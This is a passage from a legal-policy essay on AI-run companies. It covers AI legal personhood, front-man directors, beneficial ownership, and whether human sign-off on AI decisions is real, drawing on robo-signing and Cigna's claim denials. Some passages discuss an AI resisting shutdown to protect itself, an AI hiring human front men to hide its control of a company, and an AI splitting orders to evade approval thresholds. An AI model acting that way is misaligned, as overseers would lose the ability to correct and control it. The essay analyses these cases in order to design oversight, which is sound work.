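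Salib and Goldstein reject simpler remedies. Legal duties backed by penalties would add little deterrence, because the AI already expects humans to shut it down. A right not to be shut down would give humans nothing in return, and the AI would have little reason to believe humans would keep respecting it. An agreement not to destroy each other would also fail, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue.

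Even in the invented example, trade doesn't guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking. The argument also works only if humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI labour could become so valuable that AIs would pay humans to do less valuable work, even work the AIs could do better themselves. That could be true for quite a long time, but it leaves largely open how much humans would earn. Owning property would also make an AI more powerful if peace failed. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that catastrophic conflict could still happen in many ways.

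The argument gives little support to Delaware's draft. An AIC can own property and make contracts, but its member can retrain the manager, take out profits as long as enough capital remains, or dissolve the company at any time. An AI that disagreed with the member could not count on keeping anything it earned, so it would have nearly the same reason to resist as before. An A-corp would have human owners too, though their power over its AIs would depend on the details of the law. An Argentine company with no shareholders would come closer to what Salib and Goldstein want, because no owner could take its assets. But a legislature can't give the member an off-switch and also promise the AI that nobody will use it, so the features that would reassure the AI would also most worry anyone who wants humans to keep control.

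### Splitting a business to avoid paying

Claudio Zucca's warning about splitting concerns the human owners more than the AI. In the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, he argues that capital requirements applied to each company separately become ineffective if an owner can divide a business among many cheap entities. He adds that owners don't need a separate company for every machine, since groups of a few machines preserve most of the protection.

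Owners were splitting businesses into many companies long before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York case that *How to Count AIs* cites, the defendant owned ten taxi companies with two cabs each. A pedestrian hit by one of the cabs tried to hold him personally liable, but the court refused on the facts as pleaded. *How to Count AIs* responds to the worry about splitting in a footnote, arguing that registration and capital cost money and that the telephone company AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. That is a fair reason to doubt that every AI agent will have its own company, but splitting can be a problem with far fewer companies, as it was with the taxi owner's ten.

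Delaware's draft would make splitting more expensive. Each AIC would owe $1,000 a year in tax and hold its own minimum capital. Suppose the minimum were $50,000 and a business had 100 delivery robots. One AIC per robot would tie up at least $5 million in cash and cost $100,000 a year in tax. Twenty AICs with five robots each would tie up $1 million and cost $20,000. But a person injured by one of those robots might be able to claim only about $50,000 of the group's $1 million or more. The member's duty to pay in more capital could solve the problem if courts enforced it literally, because all twenty companies would have the same member.

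Splitting also doesn't spread the risk of a defect in a model that all the companies share. Zucca compares the arrangement to a securitisation, in which a lender packages loans and sells them to investors. The developer resembles the lender, and the victims resemble investors who never chose the investment and can't price its risk. Rules for securitisations make the lender keep at least 5 per cent of the risk. Zucca calculates that an AI developer would have to keep nearly all the loss that the companies using its model can't pay.

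Even strict capital rules might not prevent such failures. Insurance regulators commonly require enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If a shared defect would cause a disaster once in 1,000 years, the required capital would not cover most of the loss. Halving that risk might therefore barely reduce the capital a developer must hold. Zucca would make developers liable for defects in their models and require them to hold capital against that liability.

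He would also add together the liability of all companies under common control. This would defeat splitting if officials could see who controlled the companies. But if the owner hired twenty students to hold one company each, the companies would appear unrelated.

### Whether a firm that could hide would register

The case for giving AI-run firms their own legal form assumes that they would use it. The alternative for most of them is an ordinary LLC with a human member who lets an AI run it, which is simpler than an offshore company or an anonymous network. Such an LLC is easy to form and already has limited liability. It needs no minimum capital, committee approval or warning in its name, and the law does not presume that its software intended anything.

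An AIC would make the agent's authority to make contracts clear and give the member extra protection against the claim that the company was only the member's instrument. The state might also exempt the business from a troublesome licensing rule. These advantages would appeal mostly to firms that have lawyers and expect officials to look at them. A firm that planned to send false invoices would gain almost nothing by registering. The sandbox could therefore produce useful evidence about how careful firms behave, but officials would be unwise to draw conclusions from it about other firms.

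Arbel, Goldstein and Salib largely accept this. They expect many customers to prefer dealing with a registered company that can pay its debts, but *How to Count AIs* gives four reasons why this preference won't be enough. Accident victims don't choose who injures them. A dishonest AI can present false credentials. Some customers, such as money launderers, want anonymity themselves. Others would rather not check, because checking takes time and might lose them a sale. The paper therefore proposes eventually requiring AI agents to register before they do anything of economic importance, and requiring businesses to check that they have. A business that failed to check might share the liability, and unregistered agents would lose access to ordinary financial services.

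At that point the proposal also bans something: AI agents that trade without registering. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's doubts about prohibition would apply to this ban too, but probably less strongly. A total ban forces every AI-run business to hide or close, whereas registration gives honest owners a legal option and lets investigators concentrate on the much smaller number who don't use it. Banks and sellers of computing power could refuse unregistered agents without losing all their AI customers. A government that made registration too expensive would lose most of this advantage, so the capital and liability rules that protect victims best may also drive more firms into hiding.

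A front man could still get round the requirement, because the A-corp proposal would add no identity checks for humans who trade on their own account. A man could open a business account, put his name on every contract and let an AI make all the decisions. To a bank, his account would look like any other sole trader's. He would be personally liable for the business's debts, so a rich man would be foolish to agree, but a poor one might do it for a few hundred dollars a month.

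## Whether the law can tell a front man from a person in control

Hoel and Aguirre's control requirement would work only if courts could tell a front man from someone who really runs the business. Courts have long exposed front men, and they are fairly good at it once a case reaches them. But they mostly do it by finding the person who was really in charge, and an AI-run company may have no such person.

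### De facto and shadow directors

British courts can treat people as directors even if nobody appointed them. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, a de facto director does work that only a director could do, so an influential sales manager doesn't count. ICAEW's *The dangers of acting as a de facto or shadow director*, a guide for accountants, adds that the person's motives and beliefs are irrelevant.

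The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Holland v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2010). Mr Holland and his wife ran 42 companies that handled the work and tax of contractors. Each company's only director was another company, Paycheck Directors, whose directors were the Hollands. When the tax scheme failed, the companies were insolvent, and the tax authority sought more than £13 million from the couple for dividends the companies should not have paid. To win against Mr Holland, it had to show that he was a de facto director of each company. He had made all the relevant decisions, but he won by three votes to two. The majority held that he had acted only as a director of Paycheck Directors, so in law the decisions belonged to that company. Lord Walker, dissenting, called this approach "the most arid formalism" and thought that anyone who takes all of a company's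 important decisions and makes sure they take effect is acting as its director.

The case also involved software, which calculated each dividend, produced what looked like the minutes of a board meeting and added a copy of Mr Holland's signature. The judges disagreed about the capacity in which Mr Holland had acted. They did not disagree about whether the program had decided anything, which was an easy question because it only did sums from timesheets.

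Under the majority's reasoning, someone who wanted to hide behind an AI might shield themselves by adding another company to the chain. But Lord Collins pointed out that Parliament had since required every company to have a human director. Fieldfisher's *What is a de facto director?* suggests this may make shadow directors easier to find, because every board now has a human who could get used to obeying somebody else.

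Section 251 of the Companies Act 2006, in *Part 10 A company's directors*, defines a shadow director as a person whose "directions or instructions" the directors are "accustomed to act" on. Someone who only gives professional advice doesn't qualify. Witney, in *Duties owed by shadow directors*, thinks it is quite hard to become a shadow director, because the directors must act on the person's advice, not just ask for it. Even so, Mayer Brown's *Appeal Court guidance on de facto directors* (2014) reports that courts have found shadow directors more readily than de facto ones.

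In August 2026 the High Court in London held the hidden controller of a property company liable for more than £900,000 for letting it trade on while insolvent. According to Solicitors Journal's *Cavendish IP Solutions v On And On Consultants*, the registered director said he signed what he was given and looked after the building work. The controller decided which creditors to pay, instructed the solicitors and eventually put the company into liquidation. He took money out through a consultancy that his wife owned on paper. The judge found no board meetings or documented decisions. The case is less useful as a guide to a contested trial, because the court had barred the defendants from defending themselves after serious failures to disclose documents. But it supports LoPucki's point that front men talk, since the registered director gave evidence.

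An Australian court reached a similar result in a case about a firm called Trinco. Its only registered director was Robin Azizi, but the court found that her brother Anthony had ultimate control, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Now suppose an AI had been giving the registered director his papers. He could still have held no board meetings, documented no decisions and signed everything. But section 251 applies only to a "person", and an AI isn't one. The court could therefore find that the director didn't run the company without being able to name anyone who did.

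### What a director may not hand over

Courts can also ask whether the front man did his own job as a director, which they can answer without knowing who was really in charge. Section 173 of the Companies Act requires directors to exercise independent judgment, and section 174 requires them to use reasonable care, skill and diligence.

The most useful recent case is *Stacks Living v Shergill* (2025), in which the High Court considered a director in name only. Irwin Mitchell's *The implications for directors' duties of the High Court's decision* (2025) explains that every director has an "irreducible" duty to learn at least something about the company's business. A director in name only can therefore be liable for misfeasance and for letting a doomed company keep trading. British courts may excuse a director who acted honestly and reasonably, but the judge held that complete inactivity is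 unreasonable by definition. A student who signs whatever an AI sends him would have no good defence under this ruling.

The duty is low, though. A front man could know "something" about the business from reading a monthly summary, without making any of its decisions. Section 173 also has an exception for directors who act in a way the company's constitution authorises, so a constitution that required the board to follow an AI might protect them from a claim under that section, but not from a claim of carelessness.

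*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that directors who never think about a decision are also open to challenge. But the court then applies the usual English test, named after the *Charterbridge* case, and asks whether an honest and intelligent director could have believed that the deal would benefit the company. If an AI negotiates a good price for heaters and the director signs without reading, the deal passes. The test is therefore much better at protecting the company from bad decisions than at ensuring that a human makes them.

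German law comes closer to regulating how a director relies on AI. Freshfields' *AI, Boardrooms and the Law* (2026) says that in most European countries a board cannot legally transfer its management authority to an AI system, though it can take advice from one. German scholars would apply the rules the Federal Court of Justice set for human experts in its *ISION* decision. The board must choose the expert carefully, give it a clear assignment, check that the answer is plausible and make its own assessment. If an AI recommended a new heater supplier, a director might have to find out how it had done on similar choices, tell it about the company's existing contracts, ask why the new supplier was so cheap and then decide. Freshfields adds that directors must be able to reject what the AI produces.

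These rules could catch most front men, but they would also catch many busy directors who aren't fronts. Freshfields warns that boards may soon breach their duties by *not* using AI, if its analysis becomes standard in their industry. A director would then have to consult the system and be able to show that he hadn't simply obeyed it. *Law at the Speed of AI* widens the duty further, arguing that directors ought to know about the harm that can result when staff use AI agents without approval. It reports that this happens in most organisations, often without the directors' knowledge.

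*Machine organizations*, a forum post about a future OpenAI in which machines do most of the work, points out that jailing an officer who holds the title but doesn't do the job wouldn't change how the organisation operates. The company could hire another student as its front man the next day. To work, the penalty would have to deter the next student too, or apply to whoever was paying him.

### Shams and avoidance

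A court might instead disregard the paperwork as a sham. Under the rule in *Snook v London and West Riding Investments* (1967), an English court treats a document as a sham only if all the parties to it meant it to create a false appearance. In *Snook*, the court refused to call a car-finance deal a sham because the finance company had not shared any such intention. This requirement makes the doctrine of little use against obedient directors. If a director really has the power to vote, his appointment is what it appears to be, even if he always votes as an AI suggests.

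American tax law offers a broader approach. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a woman had created a company, passed shares through it and dissolved it within days, all to reduce her tax. Each step fitted the words of the statute, but the US Supreme Court held that this was not the kind of reorganisation Congress had in mind. A legislature could similarly tell courts to disregard any arrangement whose main purpose is to let an AI make decisions that the law reserves for humans. The "main purpose" test is weak because people can have ordinary business reasons for letting an AI decide. A sole director might let an AI choose the suppliers because it chooses well, and such reasons will become more common as AI becomes more capable.

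### Beneficial owners, and companies without any

Under anti-money-laundering law, a company's beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls it. *Beneficial Ownership of Bank Accounts & Exchange of Information* (Knobel, 2026) describes the order in which banks generally search for this person. They first look for anyone with 25 per cent of the shares. If they find nobody, or have doubts, they look for anyone who controls the company by other means. If that also fails, they name the senior manager.

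The last step helps an AI-run company that uses a front man. Suppose two LLCs own each other, software runs both, and a student has the title of chief executive. No human owns 25 per cent or has control by other means, so the bank correctly follows the procedure and records the student, who is only a front man, as the beneficial owner.

US courts have sometimes been much less willing to accept formal arrangements at face value. In a case against the brothers Samuel and Charles Wyly, the trustees of a group of offshore trusts had, on paper, complete discretion over shares in four public companies. The US securities regulator, the SEC, called the arrangement "an elaborate sham system" and said the brothers had never given up control. The brothers sat on the boards of all four companies and had failed to disclose their beneficial ownership properly, according to Judge Scheindlin's opinion, in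 *Court Orders Disgorgement of Taxes Avoided in Securities Fraud Case*. In 2014 she treated them as if they had been the trustees and based the sum they had to give up largely on the tax they had avoided. Akers (2014), in *Resurrection of “De Facto Trustee” Concept*, stresses that the facts were extreme, because the trustees had followed the brothers' directions every time for over a decade. Earlier courts, including the Supreme Court, had rejected the same argument from the tax authority.

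The Wyly trusts had two very rich men behind them, but Andres Knobel, who leads research on beneficial ownership at the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, asks what happens to the concept of beneficial ownership when there is no human behind a company. ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) sets out his answer as a series of businesses with less and less human involvement. A craftsman first sells shoes himself. He then sets up a company to sell them, puts a second company above it, and adds offshore layers and corporate directors. Up to this point, each step makes it more important to find the human. Next, he has an AI design the layers and invent false identities, but he still gets the money. In the last case, somebody asks an AI to "design the most appealing shoe", and the AI decides to test its design by selling it and sets up a company to do so. That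 company has no beneficial owner to find, and Knobel thinks the concept will become increasingly obsolete.

In the Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* (2025), Knobel explains how AI differs from older ways of hiding who controls a company. If a founder arranges for two companies to own each other, no human appears in the ownership chain, but an investigator can still find him because he manages the bank accounts and signs the contracts. The same goes for a founder who uses a program to buy gold below one price and sell it above another, because he chose the prices. But if a system acts with "substantial autonomy", in ways its developers can't predict, a founder who only paid for it may have no actual influence over the company's decisions.

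Knobel proposes adding benefit to ownership and control as a test for beneficial ownership, as Colombia does by counting the right to receive dividends. Anyone who benefits from an AI-run company, especially financially, would then be a beneficial owner. This is a good way to find a rich man who lets his AI run the company and takes the profit. But the test would need to be narrowed to whoever gets what is left after everyone else has been paid, because the student's monthly fee and the landlord's rent are financial benefits too.

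To cover cases where an AI keeps the profit, Knobel proposes that every company have at least one human who is liable, with a check when the company is formed and whenever its ownership changes. He accepts that an AI could hire a nominee, but says at least one human would then be involved, "even if only nominally". The requirement would ensure that someone is liable for harm, but it would do very little to put a human in charge.

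### Whom a court could hold responsible for the AI's decisions

A court that finds an AI controlled a company can still attribute that control to a person, who may be the AI's owner, the operator who runs it as a service or the developer who trained it.

The owner is usually the best candidate for the person in control. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026) concerned a chief executive who took a great deal of advice from a chatbot. Krafton, a South Korean games company, had bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 and faced a $250 million bonus payment. Its chief executive, Changhan Kim, asked ChatGPT how to avoid it, according to Gioino's *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million bonus* (2026). The judge found that "Krafton followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations", which led it to dismiss the studio's key employees. She ordered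 that the studio's chief executive be reinstated and gave the studio more time to earn the bonus, according to eDiscovery Today's *ChatGPT's Recommendations Key in Defendant's Strategy to Take Over Plaintiff Company* (2026). The court did not need to ask whether ChatGPT was in control, because Kim had chosen the goal and Krafton had carried out the plan.

The argument gets weaker as the goal gets vaguer. If an owner tells an AI to "make money" and it decides to sell heaters and not pay the sales tax, it is hard to call the tax evasion the owner's "direction or instruction". Parliament could fix this with one sentence that treats an AI's instructions to a board as those of whoever set it to work and can replace it. The courts might reach the same result without legislation, but the majority in *Holland* preferred to leave such extensions to the legislature.

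An operator is a plausible target if it configures the agent and watches over it. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites two cases that lend this some support. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday*, a US judge let a claim proceed on the theory that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent. Neither case was about control of a company, and the *Mobley* ruling was only preliminary. A British operator could also argue that its service was professional advice, which section 251 exempts.

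It makes much less sense to call the developer a shadow director. If 50,000 companies followed the same model's proposals, its developer might owe duties to all of them, including direct competitors, without knowing most of their names. A defect in the model would be a better basis for a claim against the developer.

Some businesses may have no owner to find. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines an automated newsletter that keeps publishing, paying its bills and collecting subscriptions after every record of its owner has disappeared. If the software runs on a server that only one person or company uses, Fagan would generally make that user the owner. If it runs on a big cloud provider's machines, the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody would become the owner, and the government could offer a bounty if nobody wanted it. The new owner could be taxed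 and regulated from then on, but it would be harsh to make them pay for what the newsletter had done before.

### Six signs of real control

A court that has to decide whether a named human controls a company needs facts it can check. Arthur Sidney, a lawyer, offers a general standard in an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026). The responsible person or body must receive the relevant information, have authority over the particular function, have practical and technical means to intervene, and keep that capacity as systems and suppliers change. Sidney calls the gradual loss of this power, without anyone deciding to give it up, "authority drift". The decided cases suggest six more concrete signs:

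- **Replacement:** who can switch the AI off *and* choose what runs the business instead. The second half matters because a cloud provider can switch off thousands of customers' agents without controlling any of their businesses.
- **Goals:** who tells the AI what to aim for, as Kim did at Krafton.
- **Money:** who can actually stop a payment. In the Cavendish case, the hidden controller decided which creditors got paid.
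- **Profit:** who receives what is left over, including through a relative's consultancy.
- **Refusals:** how often the human rejects or changes a proposal. The Wylys' trustees never did.
- **Logs:** what the human saw, asked and altered before approving.

The logs may be the most valuable of these, because they record what a human front man and his employer would have settled over the phone. In *Krafton*, the chatbot sessions helped show that the company's stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO’s Bot Debacle* (2026). Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns executives that such prompts may not be privileged, so an opponent in a lawsuit may be able to obtain them. English judges already prefer records made at the time. In a £3.8 million VAT fraud case described in Taylor Wessing's *Disqualified director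 found to be a de facto director* (2024), the judge gave them more weight than oral testimony. The liquidators also accused the director of deleting the company's Dropbox account. Logs could be deleted too, so a control requirement should let courts draw adverse inferences when they go missing.

The signs shouldn't count equally, and a court could start with replacement and money. Somebody who has power over neither can't be in control, even if they attend meetings. If another human has both powers, that human is the likely controller and the named one is probably a front. If the named human has both, the refusals and the logs can show whether they use those powers. Goals and profit are most useful for finding a person who isn't named in the paperwork.

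Two people might each approve about 400 AI proposals a year. One owns a small heater business and honestly relies on the AI's advice. The other is a student whom a hidden client pays $400 a month to be the director of a similar company.

| Sign | Honest sole owner | Paid signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Owner changed AI supplier in March | Only the client has the password |
| Goals | Owner wrote them | Client wrote them |
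| Money | Owner can block any payment | Bank lists the student; client uses the login |
| Profit | Owner | Client, through "consultancy fees" |
| Refusals | 12 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
| Logs | Questions, some changes, some hasty approvals | Approvals within seconds |

The owner takes the AI's advice 97 per cent of the time but is clearly in control, because the owner can stop taking it at any time. That would be true even if the owner had never refused any of it. The student is clearly not in control, and can change things only by resigning or going to the bank in person. The client is human, so the ordinary law on shadow directors can apply to him, and a court can reach the student through *Stacks Living*.

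### Where the test goes wrong

Refusals become a less reliable sign of control as AI gets better. Suppose a careful owner catches 80 per cent of bad proposals. If 5 per cent of the AI's 400 proposals are bad, the owner should refuse about 16. If only 0.5 per cent are bad, the owner should refuse between one and two on average, and about one careful owner in five would refuse nothing all year, just like the student. A client who knew about the test could also tell the student to reject a dozen harmless proposals and ask a few questions for the log. A record of refusals therefore provides some evidence when it covers many years and large sums, as with the Wylys, but much less when it covers one year in a small company. The test also only partly deals with the separate problem of whether people who approve proposals in a hurry are really deciding.

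The test is also hard to apply to companies with many owners. A pension fund may receive much of the profit but have no say in daily business, while a board sets the goals and a finance director controls the money. No single person shows all the signs of control, even though humans may be firmly in charge. Sidney accepts that several people can share authority as long as a traceable path leads from evidence to a decision to an enforceable action. A court would have to decide whether the humans together hold the powers, which is harder to prove and easier to fake than control by one person.

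The owner of Everything, Inc., Byrnes's company with 100,000 ventures, easily passes the tests of replacement, goals, money and profit. Only the refusals and the logs would count against him, so a court that gave replacement and money the most weight would find that he has real control. The heads of many large companies that humans run today would also fail any standard of attention strict enough to change that finding.

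The result is oddest when the paid signatory has no human client. Suppose an AI hired the student through a freelancing website and keeps the profit to buy computing power. The bank will deal only with the student, so he can empty the account, and as the company's only lawful director he can cancel its hosting contracts. By the most important signs he is in control, though he may not know it if he thinks he is working for a man in Rotterdam who prefers to communicate by email.

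## Whether human approval stays real when AI does the work

The student who signs for a hidden client knows that someone else runs the business, but an employee can also become a nominal approver without meaning to deceive anyone. This happens when the employer sends over more decisions than a person could check and expects a signature on each. American mortgage companies handled court paperwork this way on a huge scale before they had AI agents, and patients accuse the insurer Cigna of doing the same with medical claims.

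### The robo-signing affidavits

In 23 US states and other jurisdictions, a lender has to go to court to take the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. The lender often files an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee confirms from personal knowledge what the borrower owes. Courts routinely decided these cases from written filings without a trial, so they relied heavily on the employee having looked at the account.

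The HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), by auditors at the US housing department, found that staff at all five of the largest companies servicing government-insured mortgages routinely signed foreclosure documents without reviewing the records, a practice known as robo-signing. A team leader at Ally Financial testified that he signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month. In an eight-hour day, 400 affidavits would leave at most 72 seconds for each. Another manager, quoted in a reader's comment on the blog post *HUD Inspector General fills in some details on robo-signing and other abuses* (2012), looked for her own name on each document and then signed it. She estimated that she signed 100 in half an hour or less, which is at most 18 seconds each.

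Wells Fargo hired a former pizza restaurant worker and a department store cashier to process these documents, according to National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans*. Staff at Wells Fargo and Chase told the auditors that some employees received titles such as vice president only so they could sign, and that the titles carried no other duties or authority. A ban on AI officers would not have prevented this, because these vice presidents were all human.

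Notaries were required to watch each person sign, as a second human check, but those at three of the companies routinely stamped documents without doing so. One notary said that Bank of America set him a target of 75 to 80 documents an hour and judged his work by it. Two of the bank's employees testified that they had raised concerns about the notaries and that managers told them to carry on. Adding a second person to approve an AI's work does little good if that person also has to keep up with the AI's pace.

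The auditors also checked whether Chase could support the debts stated in 36 affidavits. It had documents for only four of them, and three of those four were wrong. That sample is too small to estimate an error rate, but the signatures were clearly poor evidence that anybody had checked the sums.

In February 2012 the five companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, and a federal judge later approved it, according to HousingWire. More than $20 billion of it was relief for borrowers, such as smaller loan balances. The companies also had to train signers, make sure they personally reviewed reliable evidence, and keep records of every notarisation. They could no longer pay staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste.

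### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") compares each medical claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for each illness. If the claim doesn't match the list, a company doctor signs the denial, usually as part of a batch. ProPublica, a news organisation that investigated the system with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor rejected 121,000, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. A former Cigna doctor described the job as "click and submit" and said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

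Cigna told ProPublica it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a statement quoted by Hilton (2025) in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the company added that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". Cigna may be right that a matching list isn't AI. If so, a very simple program apparently produced more decisions than the doctors could examine, and an AI agent could produce far more.

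Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors operated its algorithm. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejects this reading because it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicts with the plain language of the plan. A California statute also lets only a licensed physician or another competent health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. The judge added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

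The ruling came before any trial, when the court had to assume that most of the patients' allegations were true. The judge also dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. Three of the six patients could not challenge the use of PxDx because Cigna presented uncontradicted evidence that it had handled their claims another way. By August 2026, two named patients remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit against UnitedHealth over its nH Predict algorithm was also still running in September, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

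The ruling is still the best evidence so far that a court can recognize when a human has merely signed off on a computer's decision. It depended heavily on the wording of Cigna's promise that a medical director would make the decision, whereas most company law only requires a human to hold the office of director. If a statute reserved certain company decisions to humans, as California does with medical denials, a judge could use the same reasoning against a director who approved an AI's proposals without considering them.

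### How often people accept wrong advice

Giving reviewers enough time may not be sufficient, because people with time and expertise also defer to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The researchers had made up the AI, and few businesses would keep a system that was wrong 30 per cent of the time, so these figures don't predict what would happen in a real office. They do show that expertise only partly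 protects people from deferring to a machine's mistakes.

Other experiments found much less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A director reading an AI's summary of the business would also need to notice problems the AI fails to mention, which the experiment did not test.

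Some of the difference probably comes from how much people gain by checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when correcting took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could consult an AI answered more questions and were more confident, but without a reward for accuracy they were right only about a third as often as people who had no AI. Participants overrode the AI more often when the experimenters paid for correct answers, but Bank of America's notary had the opposite incentive.

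*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, reports that earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether time pressure makes people defer more. A reviewer with 1.2 seconds can't check much, but going from two minutes to ten may achieve little if the reviewer has no reason to use the extra time.

Explanations from the AI are not a reliable remedy either. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone, but can increase it otherwise. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that people defer more as an answer gets harder to verify. This is a problem for company law because a director can check the price of 200 heaters in a minute, but checking the AI's reasoning on the most important decisions, such as whether to expand into another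 country, takes nearly as long as doing the work again.

None of these experiments followed directors who had worked for a year with an AI that was nearly always right. Such directors would probably defer to it more than people who have just started using it, and they might be justified in doing so.

### One reviewer and 5,000 decisions

A simple approval rule becomes impractical when an AI makes many decisions. In a hypothetical company, an AI makes 5,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, mostly about refunds, prices and small orders. One person approving them all would have less than six seconds for each, even without breaks. That is about five times what Cigna's doctors reportedly spent, but barely enough time to open an invoice. At two minutes each, the reviews would take about 167 hours a day and require about 21 reviewers.

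A defender of human approval can reply that nobody needs to check every decision. Checking 50 at random takes 100 minutes. If 2 per cent of the day's decisions are bad, that sample has about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Repeating the check daily for five days raises the chance above 99 per cent.

| Check | Reviewer time a day | Cost at $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|
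| Every decision, two minutes each | 167 hours | $6,667 |
| Random 50, two minutes each | 1 hour 40 minutes | $67 |
| The 30 largest, ten minutes each | 5 hours | $200 |

Sampling works well when the AI keeps making the same kind of mistake, such as charging pensioners twice, provided the reviewer recognises it. A reviewer who spots only half of the bad decisions has about a 40 per cent chance of finding one on a given day, rather than 64 per cent. Since 2 per cent of the 5,000 decisions are bad, an average sample contains one of the 100 bad decisions and the other 99 go ahead. The reviewer therefore needs the power to stop the AI and reopen similar decisions, because otherwise the company will fix one refund and carry on.

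Random sampling is unlikely to catch a rare but disastrous decision. If one contract among the 5,000 would bankrupt the company, a sample of 50 has a 1 per cent chance of including it. A threshold works better, such as requiring human approval before the company commits more than $10,000. If 30 decisions a day exceed that amount, one person could spend ten minutes on each and still check the random 50, all in less than seven hours. The threshold would need to apply to the total committed to each supplier over a month. Otherwise an AI trying to avoid delay could split a $60,000 order into seven smaller ones, even if nobody had told it to evade the rule.

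### Which duties would work

A law could combine thresholds with a short list of decisions that only humans may make, whatever the sums involved. The list could sensibly include changing the AI's goals, replacing it, borrowing heavily, selling the business and dismissing staff. California's medical rule is a useful model because it reserves denials for humans and lets insurers automate approvals, so people spend their time on the decisions most likely to hurt somebody.

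*Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely on AI less blindly if they decide before they see its recommendation, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues that combining independent human and AI judgments is more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. For one of these reserved decisions, such as buying a warehouse, a director could write down the most the company should pay, and what would make the purchase a mistake, before opening the AI's proposal. This takes enough work that it would be unreasonable to require it for 5,000 refunds.

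Written reasons are much easier to fake, since an AI can write them too. The robo-signed affidavits already gave a false reason for trusting each document when they said the signer knew the facts. But that false statement helped the government, because auditors could point to possible violations of the law against false claims. A director who replies "I consent" doesn't claim to have read anything. The law could require reviewers to certify which documents they opened, and investigators could check this against computer logs, though that would deter careless people more than determined liars.

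Planted errors would be a better test of a reviewer's attention. An inspector, or the company itself, could add ten bad proposals a month to the queue, with a safeguard to stop them taking effect. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of bad proposals would have almost no chance of missing all ten, whereas someone who approves everything would miss every one. Unlike a count of refusals, this test still works when the AI's own mistakes become rare. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test must also measure whether people leave correct output alone. The inspector should therefore also check how the reviewer handles good proposals, since a reviewer could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

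A cap on directorships addresses a different abuse, in which one nominee holds thousands of posts. With a cap of 20 companies, a full-time director could give each company about two hours a week, and it would take at least 200 people to replace one of the nominees LoPucki describes. A registrar could enforce the cap cheaply by refusing the twenty-first appointment, if it had verified each director's identity. The cap would have to make some allowance for dormant companies and for subsidiaries in the same group, which would be the obvious loophole.

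A cap on companies does nothing about a single huge one like Everything, Inc., but a cap on approvals would partly address it. If the law presumed that a genuine review takes at least two minutes, one person could approve no more than 240 decisions in an eight-hour day. Ally's 400 affidavits would have broken that rule, and nobody would have had to prove what the signer was thinking. The company could still leave small decisions to the AI, but it could not claim that a human had approved them.

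The mortgage settlement's ban on volume-based pay is probably the cheapest of these duties and is worth copying. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. A company that measures its reviewers mainly by speed shouldn't be able to rely on their signatures in court.

### What the checks cost against faster rivals

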